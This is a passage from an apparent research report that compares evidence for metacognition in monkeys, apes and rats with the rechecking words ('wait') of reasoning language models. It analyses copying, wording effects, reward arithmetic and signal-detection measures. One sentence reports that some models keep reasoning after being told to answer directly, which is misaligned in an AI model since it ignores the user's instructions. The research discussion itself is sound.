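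But a monkey can't read the strength of its memory from the screen or from its own posture. A monkey that declines because its memory is weak is using what Hampton calls a private signal, and he sees no reason why such a signal should follow different learning rules from a light or a tone. He and Crystal therefore disagree less about where the information comes from than about whether using it counts as metacognition. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes a similar distinction by the psychologist Josef Perner, between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. Hampton's monkeys behaved differently when their memory was weak, but that doesn't show that they thought about their memory. This report's claim about rechecks requires only the private signal.

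### Betting on an answer already given

Response competition also disappears if the animal answers first and expresses its confidence afterwards. *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2006) used this order with rhesus monkeys. In the memory task, a monkey saw six pictures one after another, then nine pictures together, and had to touch the one it had seen before. Before learning whether it was right, it chose between two bets for tokens it could exchange for food. A high bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong. A low bet always won one.

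If the monkey's chance of being right is p, a high bet is worth 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tokens on average. That is more than the one token from a low bet only when p is above two-thirds. The monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

Kornell and colleagues had previously trained the monkeys to bet on perceptual judgements. The monkeys immediately carried the skill over to a new perceptual task and to the memory task. They could not have done this by learning which stimuli to distrust. But a rule such as "bet low after a slow answer" would also have carried over, since in both kinds of task animals tend to be slow when they are wrong. In this experiment, slow answers did go with both errors and low bets.

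It is also unclear whether monkeys use the same signal for perception and memory. Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, found only provisional evidence for a general signal of uncertainty. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* mentions later work in which monkeys' self-assessment was more consistent within a task than across perceptual and memory tasks.

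In a second experiment by Kornell and colleagues, monkeys had to touch a set of pictures in the right order. They could work out the order by trial and error or ask for hints about the next picture in exchange for a less attractive reward, and they asked less often as they learned the order. This is a useful form of control because the monkey gets information instead of just avoiding a test. But an observer could have predicted the requests fairly well from how often the monkey had practised, and asking for a hint competed with touching a picture. The experiment therefore adds little evidence against explanations based on environmental cues or response competition.

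Chimpanzees have shown confidence in answers they had already given, without placing bets. In an experiment by Beran's group, they solved a memory task at a computer, but the food for a right answer came out of a dispenser elsewhere. They had to set off before getting any feedback, and lost the food if they arrived late. They walked to the dispenser more often after right answers than after wrong ones, but here, too, they could have been going by how long they had taken to answer.

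Allritz and colleagues found that three chimpanzees wavered more with their hands as touchscreen problems got harder, as people do. They argue that an animal that used its own wavering to decide when to skip a problem might well be metacognitive. That is a reasonable use of the word, since people judge their own answers partly by how quickly the answers came. But experimenters still have to treat hesitation as a public cue, because it can be seen or felt.

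### Bets that reaction time doesn't explain

In his doctoral thesis, *Neuronal correlates of metacognition in primate frontal cortex* (2011), Middlebrooks directly tested the hesitation explanation. He and his supervisor, Marc Sommer, also published the behavioural experiment as *Metacognition in monkeys during an oculomotor task*. In earlier betting tasks, monkeys answered with their hands and could watch or feel the movement. In this experiment, two rhesus monkeys, N and S, had their heads fixed and answered only with their eyes.

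A dim target appeared in one of four places, and 17, 33, 50 or 67 milliseconds later, masks appeared in all four. After at least half a second more, the monkey looked at one of the places to report where the target had been. It then bet on its decision by looking at one of two coloured spots. A high bet earned five drops of juice if the decision was right, but led to a five-second timeout and no juice if it was wrong. A low bet earned three drops for a right decision and two for a wrong one.

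Monkey N completed 8,735 trials and Monkey S 11,201. Both were right about 30% of the time when the masks came soonest and about 70% when they came latest, and they bet high more often as the task got easier. A monkey could produce that average pattern just by noticing how quickly the masks appeared, so Middlebrooks also analysed each delay separately. These were Monkey N's results for the shortest delay, as shares of 2,207 trials:

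| Decision | High bet | Low bet |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong | 15% | 53% |

N bet high after 72% of its right decisions and 22% of its wrong ones, although the timing on the screen was the same. Across all trials, the correlation between being right and betting high was 0.48 for N and 0.74 for S (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). These correlations stayed almost constant across the four delays.

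Reaction time could have helped the monkeys bet, since monkey N took 219 milliseconds over correct decisions and 237 over wrong ones, and monkey S took 175 and 186. But if they had bet by speed, high bets should have followed faster decisions even among correct decisions alone. That difference was only four or five milliseconds for each monkey and was not statistically significant. Middlebrooks found no significant difference among wrong decisions either. Speed may still have had some influence, but it is a poor explanation for most of the betting.

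More recent work suggests the same conclusion. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022) measured four monkeys' confidence by having them wager time. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, those monkeys used reaction time as a cue only when the experimenters disrupted part of their prefrontal cortex.

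Middlebrooks also considered whether the monkeys might simply bet low whenever they didn't see the target and had to guess. He thought this unlikely, partly because a monkey that saw nothing could abandon the trial without penalty. The table gives stronger evidence against it. Blind guesses among four places should be right 25% of the time, but only 9 of every 62 decisions that N followed with a low bet were right, or about 15%.

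N must therefore have had some information that its decision was wrong, beyond not having seen the target. It may sometimes have looked somewhere other than where it had registered the target, in which case a low bet afterwards would be a clear example of error detection. Or something in the room or on the screen may have differed, unnoticed, after right and wrong eye movements. Comparing reaction times wouldn't reveal such a cue.

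The monkeys learned through training to use whatever signal they had. Monkey S's bets were almost unrelated to its decisions until about day 13 on the full task, and they levelled off around day 23. S may have had the signal all along without having learned to use it, which is an example of monitoring without control. Failing to bet well early in training is therefore weak evidence that an animal can't monitor itself.

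### Looking before choosing

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter introduced a test that needs much less training in *Do apes and children know what they have seen?* (2001). They hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view of the subject and sometimes behind a screen. The subject could choose only one tube but could first bend down and look through them. Chimpanzees, orangutans and young children looked more often when they had not seen where the food went. Marsh (2019) points out that looking for food is natural behaviour, so the experimenter doesn't have to teach it with many rewards.

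Hampton and colleagues repeated the test with rhesus monkeys and four tubes in 2004. On both kinds of trial, the food was equally likely to be in any of the tubes, so its location did not indicate whether looking would help. The experimenters also ran few test trials to give the monkeys little opportunity to learn which situations required looking. Rosati and Santos (2016), in *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, reduced that opportunity further by giving each of 120 monkeys a single decision. Monkeys that had seen the baiting tended to search the correct place, while those whose view had been blocked tended to go to a central spot from which they could check both possible places.

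Response competition is harder to exclude here. A monkey that knows where the food is may fail to look because it reaches so quickly, not because it has judged its own knowledge. If so, better food should strengthen the urge to reach and reduce looking. But when Call varied the food in a later study, apes looked more often when it was better, even if they had already seen where it was. People likewise check twice when more is at stake. However, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* notes that apes may simply enjoy looking at good food, which would make this result less informative.

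The animal might also be following a routine of looking around until it sees food and then taking it. One of Call's results counts against this. When he shook a tube so that the food rattled, apes that could use the sound looked into the tubes less often, although they still hadn't seen any food. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (2025) raises the related concern that most of these tests offer only one way to search, so a learned exploration routine can look like a strategy.

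Changing how much effort looking takes is a good way to detect a routine. When experimenters made looking harder, apes cut back on looks they didn't need but still looked when they hadn't seen the food. Capuchins looked less whether or not they had seen it. In another study, capuchins also peered into bent tubes that could never show them the food and into transparent tubes where they could already see it, which is close to an animal version of habitual rechecking.

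The results for macaques vary between individuals. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (2024), some monkeys cut unnecessary looking when looking took more effort, and some looked more when the food was better. Only one monkey did both, and the group as a whole did not show this pattern. Monkeys sometimes looked even though they already remembered where the food was, so a check doesn't always mean the animal has forgotten.

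In *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*, Basile and colleagues (2015) tried to distinguish between seven explanations, including response competition, the monkey's own behaviour as a cue, and a general search routine. They replaced the tubes with a computer task in which a monkey could either take a memory test immediately or see the answer again first.

Three other explanations were more specific to this kind of test. A monkey might have learned a fixed response to each type of trial, looked because something unexpected had happened, or remembered the right place by keeping its body turned towards it. Animals have used body position this way. In an early memory experiment, animals in a start box had to remember which of several doors hid food, and some did so by continuing to face the right door.

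Basile and colleagues found no evidence for any of these six explanations. Their results repeatedly supported the seventh, that the monkeys monitored their memory. The monkeys asked to see the answer when their memory was poor, whether by chance or because the experimenters had made it worse. The researchers also found limited evidence that the monkeys monitored how easily a memory came to mind.

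Testing rival explanations on one task with the same monkeys helps because separate experiments can each leave a different explanation open. A critic can't easily explain the tube results by response competition and the betting results by hesitation when a single task tests both explanations. Crystal considers this approach more productive than arguing about flaws in particular associative models, although he would still want to know whether a model without metacognition could produce the same results.

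### When monkeys are confident for the wrong reason

In *A metacognitive illusion in monkeys* (2017), Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon had monkeys match pictures from memory and bet on their accuracy either before or after the test. Some pictures had higher contrast, which made them easier to see. Contrast affected the monkeys' bets but not their accuracy. If the monkeys had direct access to the strength of their memory, their confidence should have changed only when their memory did.

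Psychologists call this ease of processing "fluency", and it is often a useful guide, since things that are easy to see are usually easy to recognise. Suppose a monkey is right on 70% of tests at both levels of contrast, but bets high on 80% of the high-contrast tests and only 60% of the low-contrast ones. Contrast would then be changing its confidence but not its accuracy. The simplest interpretation is that the monkey infers how well it is doing from several clues, including how easy the picture was to see, and that the inference goes wrong when a clue is misleading.

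An associative account is less natural here. Contrast did not predict accuracy in these tests, so the rewards gave the monkeys no reason to bet more on the clearer pictures. But earlier experience may have given them a preference for clear pictures. The illusion shows only that direct access can't be the whole basis of the monkeys' confidence. It is not by itself evidence for a private signal, because contrast is visible on the screen.

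The appearance of the stimulus can't fully explain the bets either, because Monkey N's bets distinguished right decisions from wrong ones even when the timing on the screen was the same. A mixture of clues fits both results. Ferrigno et al. (2019) say that monkeys' confidence, like human confidence, is based at least partly on salient features of the stimuli. Middlebrooks lists some clues people use to judge their memory, including familiarity with the subject, how quickly an answer came and how much related information came with it.

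Separate lines of evidence suggest that monkeys use more than one cue. Brown and colleagues let monkeys decline a four-choice memory test and see the picture again. The monkeys were less accurate when they had to decide before the test than when the test pictures were already in view. With the pictures in view, they could use how familiar each one looked as well as what they were holding in memory. This familiarity is internal to the monkey but depends on a picture on the screen, so public and private information can't always be clearly separated.

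The illusion gives experimenters a reason to equalise anything that makes a problem look easy, since confidence may depend on appearance instead of accuracy. It also means that self-monitoring can be real without being accurate, because a monkey can have a private signal and still misread it.

### Rats, pigeons and the current evidence

The rat experiment by Foote and Crystal, which Jozefowiez and colleagues modelled, used the same order of events as Hampton's memory test. Three rats heard a sound, then chose between two openings, one to accept the test and one to decline it. The levers for "short" and "long" appeared only after a rat had accepted.

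Response competition therefore can't explain why the rats declined hard tests more often, and hesitation over the levers is unlikely to, because the levers hadn't appeared yet when the rats declined. But the hard sounds were always near the middle of the range of lengths, so a rat could have learned to decline after sounds of that length. Foote and Crystal had planned to test whether the behaviour would transfer to new conditions, but Crystal came to doubt the evidence when associative models reproduced the main results.

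Later work with rats is more encouraging. *Rats know when they remember* (Templer, Lee and Preston, 2017) reported transfer across memory tests with odours. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* (2023) adds evidence from information-seeking, though routines or response competition might explain the searching, as with the tubes.

Pigeons have done worse. Inman and Shettleworth suggested in 1999 that pigeons might show signs of metacognition in a memory task, but in *Memory without awareness* (2008), Sutton and Shettleworth found no such ability. Hampton warns against concluding from such failures, including those of the capuchins that hardly skipped, that the task must need more than associative learning. Species also differ in attention, impulse control and motivation, any of which could make an animal fail. Crystal makes much the same objection and adds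 that a better test may later find metacognition where earlier ones did not.

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2025) describes a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. It gives a high rating to the evidence for chimpanzees, orangutans, gorillas and rhesus macaques, which succeeded on several kinds of test with appropriate controls. Bonobos, Japanese macaques and capuchins get a moderate rating because their results are mixed or come from only one kind of test. The only study of lemurs found no evidence of metacognition, but looking may have been too easy in that study to reveal a choice.

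Hampton (2019) writes that some monkey metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private mental states, a somewhat stronger position than he took ten years earlier. Crystal, writing the same year, thought that announcing a consensus would not resolve the controversy. Like Jozefowiez and colleagues, he wanted a working model of metacognition, and then an experiment whose results the model could predict and its rivals couldn't. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* also recommends computational models, along with testing the same species on several tasks.

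## What besides a detected error could make a model write "wait"?

Hampton's four explanations for why an animal might decline a test (environmental cues, the animal's own behaviour, response competition and a private signal) all have rough equivalents in a reasoning model. A model can respond to how a question is worded, to what it has already written, or to a clash between two answers. A model may also write "wait" because it has learned to copy text containing the word, an explanation that doesn't apply to monkeys. Training on outcome reward can then make the word more or less common for reasons that may have little to do with detecting errors.

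### Copying

Kou and colleagues could trace when the open model OLMo-3 began writing "wait", because its developers released versions from every stage of training. After pretraining on general text, the model wrote the word about 0.04 times per thousand tokens on mathematics problems. After the next stage, whose data included reasoning traces, the rate rose to 4.03. So OLMo-3 seems to have picked up the word mainly from those traces.

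Models can make some use of the word "wait" before any reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested models during pretraining by giving them reasoning that led to a wrong answer. In one example, a model given its own incorrect reasoning followed by "Wait," continued with "I think I got it wrong".

A model that learns to write "wait" by copying reasoning traces also learns when to write it, so its rechecks aren't random. If "wait" mostly follows mistakes in the traces, the model will tend to write it after text that looks like a mistake. Signals that don't appear in the text are harder to pass on. Suppose the original model wrote "wait" after a near tie between "7" and "9". The trace includes the "7" and the "wait" but not the near tie. The new model could still learn the connection if its own probabilities tend to be close in the same places, but cues in the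 text are easier to learn from.

### What 800 examples can do

Very little training can add or remove written doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, fine-tuned several models on 800 traces in which "wait" appears 77 times on average. That is far too few examples to teach much mathematics, yet accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose by a factor of up to 2.6 in three models. It fell in others that started with similar accuracy but assigned very low probability to words like "wait" before fine-tuning.

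The same group also trained models not to express uncertainty. They told each model to solve problems that way, kept 800 traces with correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on them. The largest model they tested, a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, dropped from 80% to 43% on the AIME. Smaller models got worse too, but the exam has only 30 problems, so one model's fall from 16.7% to 3.3% is a difference of four problems.

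In a second paper by much the same team, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800 of its own correct traces. Training on traces it had written normally, the control, left its AIME score roughly unchanged (55% before, 51% after). Training on traces it had written with the solution in view, which contained little doubt, cut the score to 20%.

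However, the doubt-free traces were about 2,000 tokens long instead of 12,000, so the model may have done worse because it had less working-out to copy, rather than less doubt. The researchers then penalised ten doubt words directly during reinforcement learning. Performance fell again, though by less, and the traces again became shorter, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from the effect of length.

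Kim and colleagues conclude that expressing uncertainty is a linguistic habit that models pick up easily. Their results show that a model can start expressing doubt without long training, but not what triggers the doubt afterwards. Eight hundred examples are probably too few to build an error detector, but they may be enough to teach a model to connect a word to a signal it already has. Similarly, monkey S in Middlebrooks's experiment took about three weeks to learn to bet well, but it may have had the necessary signal from the beginning.

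Another experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that a recheck can help even if no doubt inside the model caused it. They collected wrong solutions from two base models, cut each one off at a point between 20% and 90% of its length, and let the model continue. In some runs they first inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" About 15% of the failed solutions then reached the right answer. When they cut at 90% and inserted nothing, almost none did.

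The experimenters inserted the sentence regardless of the model's activations at that point. A successful recheck is therefore weak evidence that the model had detected an error before writing "wait", since the word itself can start a search that finds one. All the solutions in this experiment were wrong, so the results don't show how often the same sentence would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

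### Irrelevant wording

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied small models that DeepSeek had trained on a mixture of direct solutions and solutions that backtracked and checked. Such a mixture doesn't explain why one problem got a direct solution and another got a lot of checking. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the models would choose between the two based on whatever happened to differ between the examples.

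They tested this by choosing the first word of the trace for the model. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently produced long traces with backtracking, but a small change, such as starting with "To" instead, could switch the model to a different style on the same question. So a word unrelated to the problem could determine whether the model checked its work.

The models often chose an unsuitable style. On questions like "What is the capital of France?", they tended to reason at length, which made their answers worse. On questions like "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?", they mostly worked straight to an answer, although such problems are easy to get wrong (the answer is 12). Making them start with words like "Okay" improved their performance on these problems by up to 60%. Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of style correlated with irrelevant features of the wording, not with the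 structure of the problem.

This is nearly the reverse of self-monitoring, because the models checked more where checking was least useful. But a model produces its first word before it has done any work that could be wrong, so the result is strong evidence about what puts a model into a checking style and much weaker evidence about what triggers each "wait" after that. The models were also small and had learned their reasoning by imitation, so models with extensive reinforcement learning of their own may be better at checking where it is useful.

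The same paper also gives a reason to doubt private signals. In an artificial task, a model had to pick one of two branches without any information about which was correct. Fine-tuning on successful solutions made it increasingly confident in its choice, until it was highly confident whether or not it was right. A model trained this way could monitor its own confidence perfectly and still learn little about its errors.

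### A first guess that disagrees

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, proposed something like response competition for models. They proposed that a model forms a rough guess at the answer when it reads the question, and keeps rechecking if the answer it later works out is different. Their simplest example is counting the times "r" occurs in "strawberry". R1's immediate guess is two, so when it counts three, it treats the count as a possible mistake.

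To measure the guess, Dang and colleagues had each model answer every question 64 times without reasoning. They split the questions into two halves by how far these guesses were from the final answer. Across three models and three main tasks, traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half where the guesses were further from the final answer.

Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer traces. But the models took about the same number of tokens to reach their first worked answer no matter how much the guess disagreed with it, so the extra length came afterwards. The AIME halves contain only 15 problems each, but the other tasks are larger.

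In a second experiment, the researchers changed the guess by fine-tuning a model on 50 rephrasings of a statement about how often a letter occurs in a word. They then asked the model about that word. Compared with fine-tuning on statements of the same truth value about other words, false statements made its traces 28% longer and true statements made them 31% shorter. This is good causal evidence because the question stays the same and only the model's stored belief about the answer changes.

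Dang and colleagues' other intervention is harder to interpret. They deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached its first answer, and the rest of the trace shrank by 31% to 53%. They take this to mean that the question keeps reviving the first guess. But without the question, the model has little to check its work against, so ordinary checking should shrink too. They also found that the model draws on the question more than four times as strongly when it writes a recheck word as at other times, but a person checking an answer would also reread the question.

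If a clash with a first guess causes a recheck, the model is using information that isn't written in the trace. Whether this amounts to self-monitoring depends on how well the clash tracks errors. In one counting task, R1's most common guess was right on 55.8% of questions, and its worked answer on 99.2%. Suppose the two go wrong independently and never agree on a wrong answer. A clash then raises the chance that the worked answer is wrong from 0.8% to only about 1.8%:

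0.008 / (0.008 + 0.992 × 0.442) ≈ 0.018

On the 2024 AIME, two of the three models never guessed right and R1 guessed right on only one problem, so almost every correct answer differed from the model's guess. Rechecks triggered by this mismatch would mostly be of correct work.

A clash between a model's guess and its calculation could be more informative in subjects where its guesses are good. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against dismissing a model's method just because people do the task differently. If such a clash reliably indicated errors that an outside reader missed, it would satisfy this report's claim, even though one could also call it response competition.

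### When does rechecking pay?

Outcome reward depends only on the final answer, not on whether a recheck was justified, so we can calculate when a recheck raises the expected reward. Let p be the chance that the current answer is wrong, r the chance that a recheck corrects a wrong answer, h the chance that it makes a right answer wrong, and c the penalty for rechecking, as a fraction of the reward for a right answer.

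If the model stops now, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it rechecks once and then stops, the expected reward is

(1 − p)(1 − h) + pr − c

The first term covers right answers that survive the recheck and the second covers wrong answers that it repairs. Subtracting 1 − p leaves a gain of pr − (1 − p)h − c, which is positive when

p > (h + c) / (r + h)

If r = 0.3 and h = 0.01, a recheck repairs three wrong answers in ten and spoils one right answer in a hundred. With no penalty for rechecking, the threshold is 0.01/0.31, or about 3%. With a penalty of 0.02 per recheck, it is 0.03/0.31, or about 10%.

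| Chance that the answer is wrong | Gain from a free recheck | Gain if a recheck costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.007 | −0.027 |
| 5% | +0.006 | −0.015 |
| 20% | +0.052 | +0.032 |
| 60% | +0.176 | +0.156 |

Suppose a model has an error signal that distinguishes moments with a 5% chance of error from moments with a 60% chance. If rechecking carries no penalty, the model should recheck at both. A model with no error signal, which has only its average error rate of 20% to go on, should also recheck every time. The two would behave identically, and both would appear to recheck out of habit. Near-constant rechecking can therefore be the best policy even for a model that monitors itself well. With a penalty of 0.02 per recheck, the first model should stop rechecking at the 5% moments, and its behavior would start to reflect its error signal.

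The same arithmetic explains why a model might recheck the same answer many times. After one recheck, the chance of error is

p′ = h + (1 − r − h)p

With the values above, three rechecks reduce the chance of error from 20% to 14.8%, then 11.2%, then 8.7%. If each recheck carries a penalty of 0.02, the model should stop after the third, because 8.7% is below the threshold. With no penalty, it should never stop, because the chance of error approaches the threshold for that case, 3.2%, without reaching it. In practice, a second recheck probably repairs less than the first, since the model may repeat its oversight, so rechecking should stop being worthwhile sooner.

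The true value of h may be smaller than 1%. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) forced a 7-billion-parameter model to answer at fixed points within each trace. In 9 of 262 traces (3.4%), an early forced answer was right and the final answer was wrong. That rate covers a whole trace, so if a trace contained ten rechecks, each would spoil about 0.3% of right answers, and the threshold for a free recheck would be near 1%. Some of the nine early answers may also have been right by luck.

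DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero didn't penalize length, so c was close to zero unless a trace was about to reach the maximum length. Other developers do add a penalty. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small models that answer questions about images, and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward each time a model reconsidered its answer, to discourage reconsideration that wasn't worth the computation. They also trained the models to estimate whether each intermediate answer was correct, because a reward for the final answer doesn't teach this explicitly.

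### Signs of a reinforced habit

Training does not necessarily teach a model to follow the threshold that would maximise reward. In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning raised the rate of "wait" from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens. Kou and colleagues also measured the rate on other problem sets, and it rose from 4.6 to 17.1 on grade-school word problems but only from 5.0 to 7.4 on the much harder 2024 AIME. A model that rechecked in response to likely errors should recheck more on harder problems. Easy problems need less working-out, so checks may make up more of the trace, but the result still suggests that much of the added rechecking was habit.

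Habit doesn't explain all of the increase in "wait" after reinforcement learning, though. In the planted-error test, the base model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the error-free copies. After reinforcement learning, those rates rose to 73.7% and 25.4%. A habit that grew regardless of errors would not have widened the gap this much.

Outcome reward doesn't always encourage the word either. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 traces full of "wait" and then applied their own version of reinforcement learning. The word disappeared completely, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. It also disappeared when longer traces were allowed. One possible reason is that the model had copied the word without learning to correct errors. If a recheck has only a 0.01 chance of correcting a wrong answer (r) and a 0.01 chance of spoiling a right one (h), then even if it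 used no extra compute, it would help only when the answer was more likely wrong than right. Kim and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased doubt words in one model and reduced them in another that used them more to begin with.

Their experiment on supplied solutions gives some of the best evidence for habit. On 100 problems that a 7-billion-parameter model usually got wrong, they compared its normal attempts with attempts in which it could see a correct solution, with or without the reasoning trace.

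| What the model could see | Correct answers | Doubt words per attempt | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 182.5 | 13,054 |
| A correct solution without its trace | 78% | 159.8 | 12,036 |
| A correct solution with its trace | 98% | 8.8 | 1,873 |

The short solution cut the share of wrong answers from 70% to 22%, but doubt words fell by only 12%, hardly more than the length of the attempts did. If doubt closely followed the chance of error, it should have fallen much further. It isn't a fixed reflex either, since it nearly vanished when the model could see the full trace, perhaps because the model then had a complete text to follow.

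The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes similar persistence in other situations. Some models continue reasoning after being told to answer directly, or discard a correct answer that the experimenter has given them. When a question lacks necessary information, they often detect this early and then repeat the same doubts in their reasoning.

A sensible policy would produce many rechecks that change nothing if rechecking took very little compute, although researchers sometimes treat such rechecks as evidence of habit. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) had GPT-5 classify Qwen3-8B's rechecks, and found that most confirmed an existing result and few corrected one. If a result has a 5% chance of being wrong and a recheck repairs 30% of errors (r = 0.3), rechecking at so little compute is worthwhile on average, even though only 1.5% of rechecks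 repair anything.

Blocking the words is another way to find out whether they matter. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, prevented two models from writing "wait", "hmm" and a few dozen other words. Accuracy often stayed the same or rose, and the models could still check their work without them.

The accuracy results are less clear. Yu and colleagues limited traces to 4,096 tokens, and their 7-billion-parameter model scored only 21.6% on the 2024 AIME with no words blocked. The same model scored 55% in tests by Kim and colleagues, which allowed much longer traces. Under a tight limit, blocking these words may help just by getting the model to its answer before it runs out of tokens. When Kim and colleagues blocked nine doubt words in two larger models, performance dropped by around 10%.

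### From animals to models

Deferring feedback to the end of a block was an important control in the monkey experiments, but it rules out very little for a model. Outcome reward always arrives late, and training still works because it averages over a huge number of traces. If "wait" tends to help after a certain kind of text, traces with "wait" there will be rewarded slightly more often, and the model can learn the association. However, researchers can test a model with its weights fixed, so that it can't keep learning from rewards during the test as a monkey may.

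One recheck can also lead to another without any new sign of error, because a model reads everything it has written. Unlike an animal's brief hesitation, a "wait" remains in the trace and can affect every later token. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote more chains such as "Wait, wait". Dang and colleagues describe extreme cases in which early rechecks encourage more rechecks until the model repeats the same text indefinitely. Any test has to account for the model's own words as a public cue.

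Uncertainty inside a model could in principle affect what it writes later, even if the model never puts that uncertainty into words. When a model of this kind produces a token, it draws on the activations it computed at earlier tokens as well as on the words. A near tie between "7" and "9" could make a "wait" more likely a few tokens later, even if nothing in between expresses doubt. Kim and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that uncertainty can't affect later text until the model verbalizes it.

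Differences in preparation can also make a comparison unfair. Monkeys practise a skip response for thousands of trials, while experimenters often give a model a new task with no practice. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people seemed to handle deeply nested sentences better than language models, but only the people had received instructions and training. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Similarly, a model that fails to recheck after an error may have the error signal but lack practice with the required response, or room in its trace.

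The biggest advantage of models as subjects is that an experimenter can return them to exactly the same state. A monkey faces each trial only once, with whatever attention and memory it has at that moment. With a model, the experimenter can stop a trace at a chosen token and generate a hundred continuations from there. If 30 of them begin with "wait", the chance of a recheck in that state is about 30%.

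If a model continues the same text a hundred times from the same activations and 30 of the continuations contain a "wait", the random choice of tokens explains why those 30 contain it and the other 70 don't. Self-monitoring could explain why the chance is 30% in one state and 5% in another, but not why a model wrote "wait" on one particular run.

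## How can one measure whether rechecks track errors?

If a model rechecks 30% of the time in one state and 5% of the time in another, this points to self-monitoring only if its work is more likely to be wrong where it rechecks more. To find out, a researcher needs many states from many traces, and has to record two things about each: whether the work so far is wrong, and whether the model rechecks next. Every state then falls into one of four cells:

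| | Model rechecks | Model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Work is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Work is right | False alarm | Correct pass |

Psychologists use the same table to study human confidence, with confidence ratings in place of rechecks. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) call deciding which tone sounded a type-1 judgement, and judging whether that decision was right a type-2 judgement. Their "hit" is high confidence in a right answer, whereas here it is a recheck of wrong work, but swapping the categories doesn't change the measures of sensitivity below.

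### Sensitivity and criterion

The hit rate is the share of wrong states that the model rechecks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right states that it rechecks. A high hit rate means little on its own, since a model that rechecks everything has a hit rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study perception, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

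d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes that each state produces an internal signal, which varies along a bell curve and is higher on average when the work is wrong. The model rechecks whenever the signal passes a threshold. d′ is the distance between the average signals for wrong and right work, and it is zero if rechecks are equally common after both. The criterion describes where the threshold lies:

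c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A model with a negative c rechecks readily, and one with a positive c rechecks sparingly.

Kou and colleagues calculated d′ and c for their planted-error test. Before reinforcement learning, OLMo-3's use of "wait" had a d′ of 0.77 and a c of 0.46. Afterwards, d′ was 1.29 and c was 0.01. So training can make a model more sensitive to errors and also more prone to recheck.

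Separating d′ from the criterion matters most for models that seem to recheck compulsively. Suppose a model rechecks 98% of its wrong states and 90% of its right ones. Its traces would look like pure habit, yet its d′ is also 0.77. The low criterion might mean only that training never penalised rechecks. Rates this high are hard to measure well, though. Because z is infinite at exactly 100%, researchers often add 0.5 to each cell of the table before calculating.

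### Why precision misleads

A more intuitive measure is precision, the share of rechecks that fall on wrong work. It can't answer the question, as two invented models with 1,000 states each show:

| | Wrong states | Rechecks after them | Right states | Rechecks after them | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 60 | 900 | 190 | 24% | 1.06 |
| Model B | 240 | 60 | 760 | 190 | 24% | 0 |

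Models A and B each recheck 250 times, and 60 of each model's rechecks fall on wrong work, so both have a precision of 24%. But model A rechecks 60% of its wrong states and 21% of its right ones, while model B rechecks 25% of each. Model B's rechecks could be random, since 24% of its work is wrong and random rechecking would give the same precision.

If w is the share of states that are wrong, then

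precision = w × hit rate / [w × hit rate + (1 − w) × false-alarm rate]

With the same hit and false-alarm rates, Model A could have a precision of 74% on a problem set where half its work is wrong, or 5% on one where 2% is wrong.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to find corrections that models began without any visible error. Across four reasoning models, an average of only 24.4% of these came in traces that really were wrong. Without knowing how many right and wrong states the models did not question, we can't tell whether they behave like model A or model B. Kim and colleagues describe the two models trained on R1's traces as better calibrated than the two Qwen3 models because their precision was higher. But in both pairs the smaller model had the higher precision, as one would expect if it simply made more mistakes. *Self-Verification Dilemma* finds that 85–95% of rechecks only confirm earlier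 work, but this figure also leaves out the right and wrong states that were not questioned.

### From one threshold to a curve

d′ has a weakness of its own, which is that it assumes the two bell curves are equally wide. Suppose the signal has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the work is right, but an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 when it is wrong. With the threshold at 0, the model rechecks 69% of wrong states and 50% of right ones, for a d′ of 0.5. With the threshold at 2, the rates are 31% and 2%, and d′ is 1.5. The apparent sensitivity has tripled although the signal is the same.

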